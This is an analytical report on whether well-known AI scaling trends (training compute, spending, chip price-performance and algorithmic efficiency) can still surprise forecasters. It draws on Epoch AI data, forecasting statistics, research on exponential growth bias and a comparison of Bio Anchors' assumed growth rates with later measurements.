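# Whether well-known AI scaling trends can still surprise forecasters who extrapolate them

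## The two claims and the trends they concern

Survey respondents, tournament forecasters, research institutes and AI companies all forecast what AI systems will be able to do at some later date and what they will cost to build. Many of the forecasts made since 2019 turned out too low. One explanation is that forecasters didn't account for developers spending more on training each year, buying more computing power with the money, and getting more out of each unit of computing power. Researchers now publish measurements of this growth, which raises the question of whether the trends can still surprise forecasters who can look them up.

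Suppose that in June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3, a forecaster estimates what language models will do three and five years later. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to the research institute Epoch AI. She imagines better methods and more careful engineering but assumes, without much thought, that training will use the same amount of computation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 68 times as many as GPT-3. Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. GPT-3's training run lasted two weeks on the hardware of the time, and Epoch AI calculates that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could finish it in under two hours.

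A forecaster with the same task in late 2026 can start from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a public dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. It estimates that computation for frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for projecting further growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. If the forecaster of 2020 had applied growth of 4.5 times a year to GPT-3, her estimate would have almost exactly matched GPT-4's figure and exceeded Grok 4's by about a third. This comparison relies on hindsight, since the rate comes from data that include those models, but it suggests how large an error a published rate can prevent.

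Two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that compute, spending and efficiency will keep growing. The second is that forecasters will keep making forecasts as if that growth were absent or much lower, without a stated reason. This report calls that habit "neglect of growth". The forecaster of 2020 went wrong because both claims were true at the time. Anyone who argues that AI will keep surprising people because compute keeps growing needs both to be true again, and evidence of continued growth does not show that forecasters still ignore it.

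### What researchers measure

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when developers find better methods or better training data, so the term covers more than algorithms. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If developers double their training compute and halve the compute needed for a given level of performance, effective compute grows fourfold.

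*Input trends* are the growth rates of compute, spending and efficiency in AI. *Result trends* are changes in outcomes such as benchmark scores, the length of tasks that models can complete, or revenue. *Extrapolation* means assuming that a measured growth rate will continue, and forecasters can extrapolate either kind of trend.

Epoch AI, the source of most published input trends, is a nonprofit that began work in 2021. It maintains public databases of chips, data centres, AI companies' finances and machine-learning models. The model database has more than 3,700 entries going back to 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Epoch AI is funded by donations and commissions, and some of the commissions come from companies whose models it measures. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned one of its mathematics benchmarks and that Google DeepMind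 commissioned the research behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's main measure of results.

The ECI is a single capability score per model, combined from many benchmarks. A single benchmark makes a poor long-run yardstick, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

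score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each model has a single C for all the benchmarks it took, so two models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on one scale. This method assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities, an assumption the paper calls false but adopts for simplicity. The ECI rescales these capability estimates, and since 4 November 2026 it has used a Bayesian version of the method, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 behind it with 164. The top score has risen by about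 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the other result trend that forecasters use most. It tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs, not by how long the model runs. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

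The ECI grows linearly and the time horizon grows exponentially, but the two seem closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). On their fitted line, the frontier's gain of 0.55 capability units a year corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in the time horizon each year. They extended the trend to October 2028 and projected a further gain of 1.65 units, about three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They called this forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

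A quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so its *doubling time* gives the same information as its yearly factor. For example, a quantity that grows fivefold each year doubles every 5.2 months.

A *median forecast* is the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. For a group, it usually means the middle answer among its members. *Underprediction* occurs when the outcome is above the median forecast. A single case is little evidence of bias, since even an ideal forecaster should underpredict on half of all questions. Underprediction shows bias only if it recurs across independent questions, and ten questions that all depend on the same jump in compute are far from independent.

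### How fast the inputs grow

The growth rates below are current figures from Epoch AI, including its more detailed analyses. The doubling times for training cost and algorithmic efficiency are calculated with the formula above.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Interval for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 4–6× (90%) |
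| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 6.6 months | – |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 1.36–1.66× (90%) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | – |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7.6 months | 2–6× |

Training compute is the best measured of these trends, but even its estimated growth rate depends on which models one counts. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 (with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2) in a table on the same page. Small differences in the annual rate become large over several years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific review, extends fivefold annual growth to 2030 and projects models with roughly 3,000 times today's training compute. Over the same five years, fourfold growth would give about 1,000 times,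 and sixfold growth nearly 8,000. The list of notable models also ends in September 2025, partly because developers often don't disclose their compute, so the recent part of the trend is based on less data than the middle.

The only published interval for spending growth comes from an older estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The dashboard's 3.5 is above that range. Either spending growth has sped up or the two estimates count different things, and it is hard to tell which without an interval for the newer figure. Company accounts also point to fast growth, though the sums cover more than training runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million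 in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Hardware improves more slowly and less evenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales. The 49% a year in the table averages over both periods. The calculation uses the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

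Algorithmic efficiency is by far the least certain input. The table's figure of 3 times a year (range 2 to 6) comes from an Epoch AI analysis of how long training runs can usefully last. Anson Ho collected the published estimates for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay that gives his own view and not the institute's. Including error bars, those estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess for training as a whole is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he warns that he might give a different number on another day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher estimate than Ho's best guess, 16 to 60 times a year for models released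 from 2023 to 2025.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The traditional figure of 3 leaves out post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, while Ho and MIRI include it. MIRI also tracks the model that reaches a given capability level with the least compute, even though another model may have reached that level earlier, and a developer who is catching up can train on the leader's outputs. The remaining differences come from limited data. An estimate requires each model's compute, capability and release date, and the compute is often secret. Some methods also assume that all companies have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers as much as nine times too high, and Ho accepts that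 the objection may be devastating.

### How the yearly factors multiply

A model's training compute is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the run, so moderate growth in each input multiplies into much faster growth in the total. Epoch AI estimated yearly growth factors of 1.41 for chip speed, 1.69 for the number of chips and 1.53 for training time. Their product is 3.65, below the 4.17 that the same analysis measured directly for training compute. The gap arises because many models lack a known training time or chip count, so each of the three trends is based on a different set of models. When the analysts used only models with data for all three inputs, the product was 4.27, close to the direct measurement.

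The growth in training compute can be roughly checked against spending. If spending on training grows 3.5 times a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, compute should grow 5.2 times a year, which is close to the 5 in the table. The figures don't cover exactly the same periods, so the agreement is partly luck.

Growth in effective compute is growth in compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5 times a year for compute by 3 for efficiency, which gives more than 10 times a year. It then multiplies by another 3 for post-training, an informal estimate by Anthropic, which brings the total above 30. The table's central figures give 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. The ends of the intervals give 8 and 36, which compound over four years to about 4,000 and 1.7 million. Either extreme requires both inputs to be at the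 same end of their ranges, so the realistic range is narrower, but it still covers much of the span between them.

The multiplication also assumes that compute and efficiency are independent, which may not be true. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the value of a better method depends on how much compute a developer applies to it. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A straight extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP puts the total gain above 20,000 times. By this estimate, the switch to transformers supplies 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better division of compute between model size and training data. Part of the apparently steady progress would then come from a few inventions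 whose benefits grow with compute, and if compute stalled, measured efficiency would improve more slowly too. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the paper applies them, so this link between the two trends remains a possibility.

### The argument

The case that well-known trends will stop catching forecasters out has four premises.

1. The inputs to AI will keep growing.
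2. Past underprediction came partly from neglect of that growth.
3. Forecasters now build the growth into their forecasts.
4. Building it in is enough to remove the error that neglect caused.

*Conclusion:* this source of underprediction is gone, even if the trends continue.

The premise that growth will continue serves to make the argument interesting. The conclusion is an "even if" claim, so it would still hold if compute stopped growing, though forecasters would then have nothing left to underpredict. The premise also covers only inputs and leaves open whether capabilities keep pace.

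The word "partly" in the second premise limits the conclusion. Ending the neglect would change forecasts a great deal if it caused most of the past error, but if it caused only a tenth, forecasters could know every growth rate and still forecast too low. Some low forecasts also don't result from neglect. Someone who expected a chip shortage to hold back training, and gave that as the reason for her forecast, had considered growth but misjudged it.

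It is easy to find forecasters who now include growth, but harder to show that forecasters in general do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list compute-centric models among the field's standard methods. These models project future AI from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training compute. In Epoch AI's review of its year, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Coefficient Giving says his team often takes parameter values for its analysis of AI timelines from Epoch's reports. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in the same review that his team took the recent rate of software progress from the ECI. But "forecasters" also includes survey respondents who may never have opened the dashboard, and even people who know a growth rate may not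 apply it in full.

The fourth premise covers two procedures. A forecaster who extrapolates inputs must pick the right growth rate and then convert the added compute into a benchmark score or a date. The conversion can be wrong even when the rate is right. A forecaster who extrapolates results, as Ho and colleagues did to 2028, skips the conversion, so the forecast depends only on the trend in results continuing.

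### Four combinations

Forecasters can err by neglecting growth that continues or by including growth that stops. These errors are easiest to see in a three-year forecast of training compute. If compute is growing fivefold a year at the start and keeps that rate, it will be 5³ = 125 times as large after three years.

| | Growth continues | Growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasters neglect it** | Outcome 125 times the forecast | Forecast correct, by luck |
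| **Forecasters include it** | No error from this source | Forecast 125 times the outcome |

A forecaster in 2020 belongs in the upper left cell of the table, and a forecaster in 2026 belongs somewhere in the bottom row. The worst case for the 2026 forecaster is that growth stops, which would make the forecast too high by as much as the 2020 forecast would have been too low. Everyone else who read the same chart would make the same error.

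A real forecast may include some growth but too little. Someone who assumes that compute doubles each year, when it actually grows fivefold, expects 8 times the starting level after three years and gets 125, about 16 times the forecast. This still counts as neglect if the forecaster has no reason for the lower rate. A *hedged forecast* gives some probability to a slowdown, so it may deliberately lie below the trend line. It will be a little low if growth continues, but less wrong than the trend line if growth stops. Assuming a slightly wrong growth rate causes a much smaller error than leaving growth out. If the forecaster assumes fivefold annual growth, the three-year forecast is about twice too high when the true rate is 4 times a year, and too low by a factor of 1.7 when it is 6.

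These are errors in compute, and errors in capability may differ in size. A good record also doesn't show that a forecaster accounted for growth in compute. If growth had stopped in 2020, the forecaster who never thought about compute would have looked well calibrated. Testing for neglect therefore requires examining how people made their forecasts as well as how accurate the forecasts were. If forecasters who demonstrably included the growth still guess too low on question after question, something other than neglect must be the cause.

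## How a trend that everyone knows can still surprise

A forecaster can know a growth rate, apply it correctly and still see outcomes exceed her forecasts several times in a row. Whether she made a mistake depends on the reason. A single surprise is an outcome to which she gave a low probability, and anyone who makes many forecasts will have a few. A run of surprises in the same direction can happen because one cause affected many outcomes at once, or because she rightly allowed for a risk that never materialised. Her forecasts have a predictable bias if someone could have known in advance, from the information then available, that raising them would reduce her errors. Only such a bias gives reason to expect her next forecast to be too low as well.

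### When an expected surprise should change the forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives 60 as her median for next year's top benchmark score and adds that the result will probably surprise her by being higher. These statements contradict each other, because if she thinks the score will probably exceed 60, then 60 isn't her median. She should raise her median now instead of waiting for next year's model, since she already expects a higher score.

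The general rule, *conservation of expected evidence*, is that the probability a person gives a claim today should equal the average of the probabilities she might give it later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI risk in an essay on predictable updating, written soon after the release of GPT-4. He imagined someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if someone asks her for a number, she may say 10%, because no frightening AI exists yet.

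Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI exists by then, and on reflection he expected to be much more worried than that once he was facing it. Similarly, a forecaster who is nearly certain that compute will grow fivefold next year can ask what she will predict once it has, and give that prediction most of the weight now.

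The rule is often misread as ruling this out, but people can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They have a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident, balanced by a 1% chance of becoming much less confident. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this to long runs. A probability can rise in small steps for years if some unlikely event would make it fall sharply. A history of upward revisions is therefore not enough reason to raise a probability immediately to where it seems to be heading.

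The rule does limit how likely large increases are. A probability p has at most a 1/x chance of growing x-fold. If the chance were greater, the average later probability would exceed p, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case. So a forecaster should never think her probability is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to rise tenfold.

A related limit lets us check individual forecasters. If someone gave an event probability q beforehand, seeing it happen can multiply her probability for any other claim by at most 1/q. Suppose a forecaster says she was 90% sure that the next model would be on trend. If it is, she can raise her probability of some later milestone by a factor of at most 1.11. If she doubles it, she was less sure of the trend than she said, she left the trend out of her earlier estimate, or she is overreacting now.

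### A sound forecast that the trend beats

Conservation of expected evidence leaves room for forecasts that are below a known trend. Suppose a quantity normally grows fourfold a year, but each year has an independent 30% chance of growth of only 1.5 times. The forecaster knows all of this. Over three years she faces these possibilities:

| Slow years | Growth over three years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
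| None | 64× | 34.3% |
| One | 24× | 44.1% |
| Two | 9× | 18.9% |
| Three | 3.4× | 2.7% |

Her one-year median is 4×, which is on the trend, because each year has a 70% chance of full growth. Her three-year median is only 24×, because growth of 9× or less has a total probability of 22%, and adding the 24× case brings the total above 50%. The trend line reaches 64×, but that requires full growth in all three years, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34%. Her forecast is sound, but if the trend holds, the outcome will be 2.7 times her median. She has no reason to raise the median, since the outcome probably won't exceed it.

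If the trend does hold, her view of the three-year total changes like this:

| | Probability of 64× | Average of the possible outcomes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34% | 34× | 24× |
| After one full year | 49% | 42× | 24× |
| After two full years | 70% | 52× | 64× |
| After three full years | 100% | 64× | 64× |

Each of her three upward revisions was the right size, though an observer who saw them in a row might suspect that she was slow to learn. At the start she had a 70% chance of moving from 34% to 49% and a 30% chance of dropping to zero, so her expected next forecast was 0.7 × 49%, or about 34%. The average follows the same rule, but the median doesn't, which is why it can stay still for a year and then jump. Anyone who tests forecasters by looking for drift in their published medians may therefore find drift even when nobody made an error.

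A small yearly risk of slow growth is enough to put the median of a long forecast below the trend. This happens once the chance that every year keeps up with the trend drops below one half. The yearly risk needed is 21% for a three-year forecast, 13% for five years, and only 7% for ten.

Some people who follow AI describe hedging their forecasts in case a known trend does not continue. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled that when GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, they gave about a 30% chance that the scaling trend would simply stop. They later moved their median date for advanced AI from about 2050 to 2030–2035, but they also listed other reasons for the change, so dropping the hedge explains only part of it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project hedges more mildly. He assumes a time-horizon doubling time of 4.5 months, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo assumes 4 months, apparently because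 Lifland gives more weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend.

Economists call this pattern the *peso problem*, a name they usually credit to Milton Friedman. Mexico had fixed the peso to the dollar for more than twenty years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones. Friedman reasoned that the extra interest reflected a real risk of devaluation, even though savers' fears would have looked unfounded to anyone who watched only the exchange rate. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell 46%. If the risk of such a fall had been 5% a year, for example, there would have been a 36% chance of twenty years without one, so savers who judged the risk correctly could easily have looked too pessimistic every year.

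This defence becomes implausible sooner when the forecaster claims a larger risk. Twenty full years in a row are easily compatible with a yearly risk of 5%, but at a yearly risk of 30%, even ten in a row should happen only 3% of the time. She should also update her estimate each year. Suppose she gives her 30% as much weight as if she had already observed ten years, three of them slow. After five more full years, the count is three slow years in fifteen, so her estimate should fall to 20%. The chance of three more full years is then slightly above one half, which puts her median forecast for three years ahead back on the trend line. If she still hedges as heavily as before, she needs a new reason, such as a limit on money or electricity that did not apply earlier.

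### How errors widen with the length of the forecast

Growth also varies from year to year in both directions, even without any slowdown. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly this variation spoils a forecast. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year lowers the starting point for every year after it. To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. Apart from a correction for small samples, the expected squared error is

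K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The second comes from estimating the growth rate from only m years of data. The two are equal when the forecast extends m years ahead. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the true growth rate contributes more than the shocks do.

The table below applies the formula with K = 0.3, close to the values Farmer and Lafond found for transistors (0.24) and hard disks (0.32). The outcome should fall within the listed factor of the forecast, above or below, about two-thirds of the time.

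| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from chemicals to DNA sequencing. Starting from many past dates, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to twenty years ahead, then compared the 6,391 resulting forecasts with what happened. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice what the simple model implied, and the model fitted only after they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other. That change widens all the entries in the table except those for one year.

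These results probably make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, but a forecaster can't know in advance which trends will last. None of the technologies improved as fast as AI compute has grown. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, and technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more.

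Uncertainty alone is no reason for a low median. In the random walk, shocks are as likely to help as to hurt, so the range of outcomes widens while the median stays on the trend line. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and the model projected the same rate of decline but still gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be above that of 2013. The hedged forecaster with the 24× median allows for slow years but not for fast years that would offset them. To forecast below the trend, one has to believe that slowdowns are more likely or larger than speed-ups. Farmer and Lafond found only weak signs of that. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, but up to eleven years ahead they could not distinguish the difference from zero.

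### Damping learned from other series

Someone who has no specific reason to expect a slowdown may still know that trends in general tend to fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, built this idea into a method now known as *damped-trend smoothing*. It estimates the current level of a series and its current change per period, and then shrinks that change by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for each further period. The forecast h periods ahead is

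level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

The forecast is a straight line when φ = 1 and flattens towards a ceiling when φ is smaller. For a quantity that grows fourfold a year, forecasting its logarithm with φ = 0.9 gives 29× growth after three years, not far above the hedged median of 24×.

The damped trend method has a strong record. Gardner and McKenzie tried it on 1,001 business, economic and population series that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues had used to compare forecasting methods. Its average error was 16.2%, compared with 18.1% for the version with a straight trend, and its advantage was larger at long range. In a later review, *Exponential smoothing*, Gardner concluded that forecasters still found it hard to beat a damped trend applied to every series. In *Why the damped trend works* (2009), Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition.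 The best fit included some damping in 70% or 84% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values.

They also explained φ as the probability, in their model, that the trend persists in each period rather than stopping or changing. Damping is then a form of hedging, with the odds learned from data. However, the damped forecast is an average, which affects how often outcomes count as surprises. Suppose a fourfold yearly trend has a 90% chance of surviving each year and stops for good when it fails. Over three years, it has a 73% chance of surviving throughout and reaching 64×, so the median forecast is 64×. The damped forecast, averaged on the logarithmic scale, is 29×. A forecaster who publishes that average will see the outcome exceed it on nearly three questions in four, even though she has no bias.

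Forecasters make a mistake when they damp a trend because damping works on average, even though the series in question has been much steadier than most. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie found that most of the yearly series in a smaller sample had strong trends. Their method damped only about a fifth of these and forecast them no better than a straight line did. A rival method that damped every series gave forecasts well below the data whenever the trend was strong. Yearly series in the M3 competition needed damping more often, in 57% or 71% of cases, so the evidence is mixed even for yearly data. The growth of training compute since 2010 looks much more like a strong trend than a typical sales figure. Any argument for damping it should rest on AI's own constraints.

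### Exponential growth bias

Hedging and damping can be right or wrong, depending on the odds, but *exponential growth bias* is always an error, because the person misjudges what a given growth rate implies. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extrapolate steeply rising series by intuition. The tenth value of a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 should be about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave answers less than half the correct size. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarised the pattern as people correctly multiplying by a constant factor but typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. In this series, that means multiplying by about 1.2 at each step instead of 2.7, which gives a tenth value of around 400.

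More data made forecasts worse in an experiment with 128 psychology students. The students saw the same curve with three, five or seven points on it, and answers with seven points were roughly a third as high as answers with three. Those who saw fewer points were more willing to write down a big number, but they weren't more sensitive to growth. A more detailed chart of AI progress may therefore do little to help a reader who extrapolates by eye.

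Later studies found the same bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed to a position or named a number. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* underestimated the growth rate of cases over the previous five days by 46%, even though the task required no forecasting. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of this research, notes that the bias also occurs among people with advanced mathematical training.

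Participants may have given these low answers partly because they expected the growth to level off, as most exponential growth in real life eventually does, but the wording of the experiments makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process would continue unchecked, and later researchers often stated the growth rate outright.

It is uncertain how much of the bias remains among professional AI forecasters. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people's accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. They told Swiss students that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked how many it would have in 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000. When they instead told students that infections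 doubled every three days, the median rose to 256,000. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million, the median answer was exactly right. METR publishes doubling times, and many AI questions ask for a date, so a good deal of AI forecasting already uses the forms that produce smaller errors.

Professional forecasters also have spreadsheets, whereas Schonger and Sele asked their students not to use calculators, and Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds per problem. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic mistakes, which a calculator can fix, from misunderstandings of how exponential growth works, which it can't. Even students who knew about the bias still showed it in Schonger and Sele's study. But a forecaster who writes down a growth rate and multiplies it out has removed most of the opportunity for error. The bias is most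 likely to persist when people lower a calculated figure because it feels too large.

### Telling a hedge from a bias

We can't tell from a single number why a forecaster chose it. Two people may both predict 24×, one because she allows for slow years and the other because he can't believe that three years of fourfold growth come to 64×. Their full distributions will probably differ. She gives the unbroken trend a 34% chance, so her 90th percentile is 64×, while his might be 30×. If the trend holds, the outcome will be within her range but far above his.

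Statisticians can test many forecasts together by recording where each outcome falls in the distribution that the forecaster gave for it, a method called the *probability integral transform*. If the forecasts are sound, about a tenth of the outcomes will fall in each tenth of the distribution. If outcomes keep landing in the top tenth, the forecaster's distributions are too low or too narrow. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used this check on forecasts of technology costs. The check is impossible when a forecaster gives only a median or only a date.

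The test needs independent questions, and AI forecasting has few of them. Suppose the hedged forecaster answers five questions like the one above and the outcome is 64× every time. If the five quantities are independent, the probability is 0.343⁵, or about 0.5%, and she has almost certainly exaggerated the risk of slow years. But if all five depend on the same growth in compute, the probability is 34%, and she may have been right.

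By a standard formula, n questions whose errors have an average correlation ρ give as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 2.0. Adding benchmarks to a survey therefore adds very little information. Forecasts from different years help more, provided their periods don't overlap, and so do questions about things that don't depend on compute.

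Using a second forecasting method on the same data doesn't create a second test either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared Moore's law, under which costs fall at a steady rate, with Wright's law, under which they fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 forecasts weren't independent, because forecasts from neighbouring years cover much of the same history and future. They therefore simulated the whole set of technologies many times and checked how often chance alone produced errors like the real ones.

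### Correcting the same error twice

A proven bias in past forecasts is a poor guide to the next one if the forecasters have changed their method. Suppose they used to predict that some quantity would double each year, but it quadrupled each year. Doubling their one-year forecasts would have removed the error. If they now predict 4×, someone who applies the old correction gets 8×, which compounds to 512× over three years, while the trend gives 64×. If they now predict 3×, their forecasts still need a correction, but only by a factor of 4/3 a year.

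The danger grows when several people adjust the same forecast without telling each other. Panel members may raise their guesses because they have read that earlier panels guessed too low, the organisers may raise the combined figure, and a reader may then raise it again. If the panel, the organisers and the reader each double an original forecast of 2×, the result is 16×. A comment on the LessWrong post describes a similar mistake among people who follow expert opinion. Someone who becomes more confident each time another expert changes sides may be counting the same evidence repeatedly. In that case, they should reverse some of their earlier updates, even though the upward trend seems to justify another increase.

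Forecasters can make the same mistake with hedged forecasts. After the trend has held for three years, the 24× forecast looks 2.7 times too low, so a forecaster might multiply the next 24× forecast by 2.7 to get 64×. But that removes the whole allowance for slow years. If each year still has a 30% chance of being slow, the "corrected" median will be too high 66% of the time.

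## What earlier forecasters left out

The second premise of the argument is that past forecasts were too low partly because forecasters neglected growth. To test it, we need to know which quantity each forecaster got wrong. Someone who assumed that spending would stay flat made a different mistake from someone who included every trend but set one rate too low, even if both arrived at the same date. Most forecasters publish too little of their working for us to tell these mistakes apart. The most detailed early forecast does include its working, which shows that its author accounted for growth.

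### The growth rates in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published Bio Anchors, a report on when *transformative AI* would arrive. The term means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or all animals performed over the course of evolution, and gave each a weight. She then projected the price of computing hardware, the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run, and algorithmic efficiency. From these she forecast when a developer could first afford the required compute, with a median date of 2050.

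The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the idea of predicting when advanced AI will arrive from the growth of computing power to Hans Moravec, who compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. In 1988 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across intellectual work, for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. His first forecast took the growth of computing power into account and was still much too early.

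It is too early to score Cotra's 2050 forecast, but her growth rates can already be compared with data. In 2025 John Crox did this for a later model by Tom Davidson, who built on Bio Anchors and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Scott Alexander applied Crox's comparison to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). The growth factors below are per year.

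| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI's data | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | 1.4 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Length of training runs | not modelled | 1.5 | 27% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Effective compute (product) | 2.4 | 10.7 | 100% |

The factors multiply, so each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product. Effective compute grew 10.7/2.4 = 4.5 times as fast as Cotra's rates imply, and the natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.51. Efficiency contributes ln(3.0/1.3) = 0.84 of that, or 55%.

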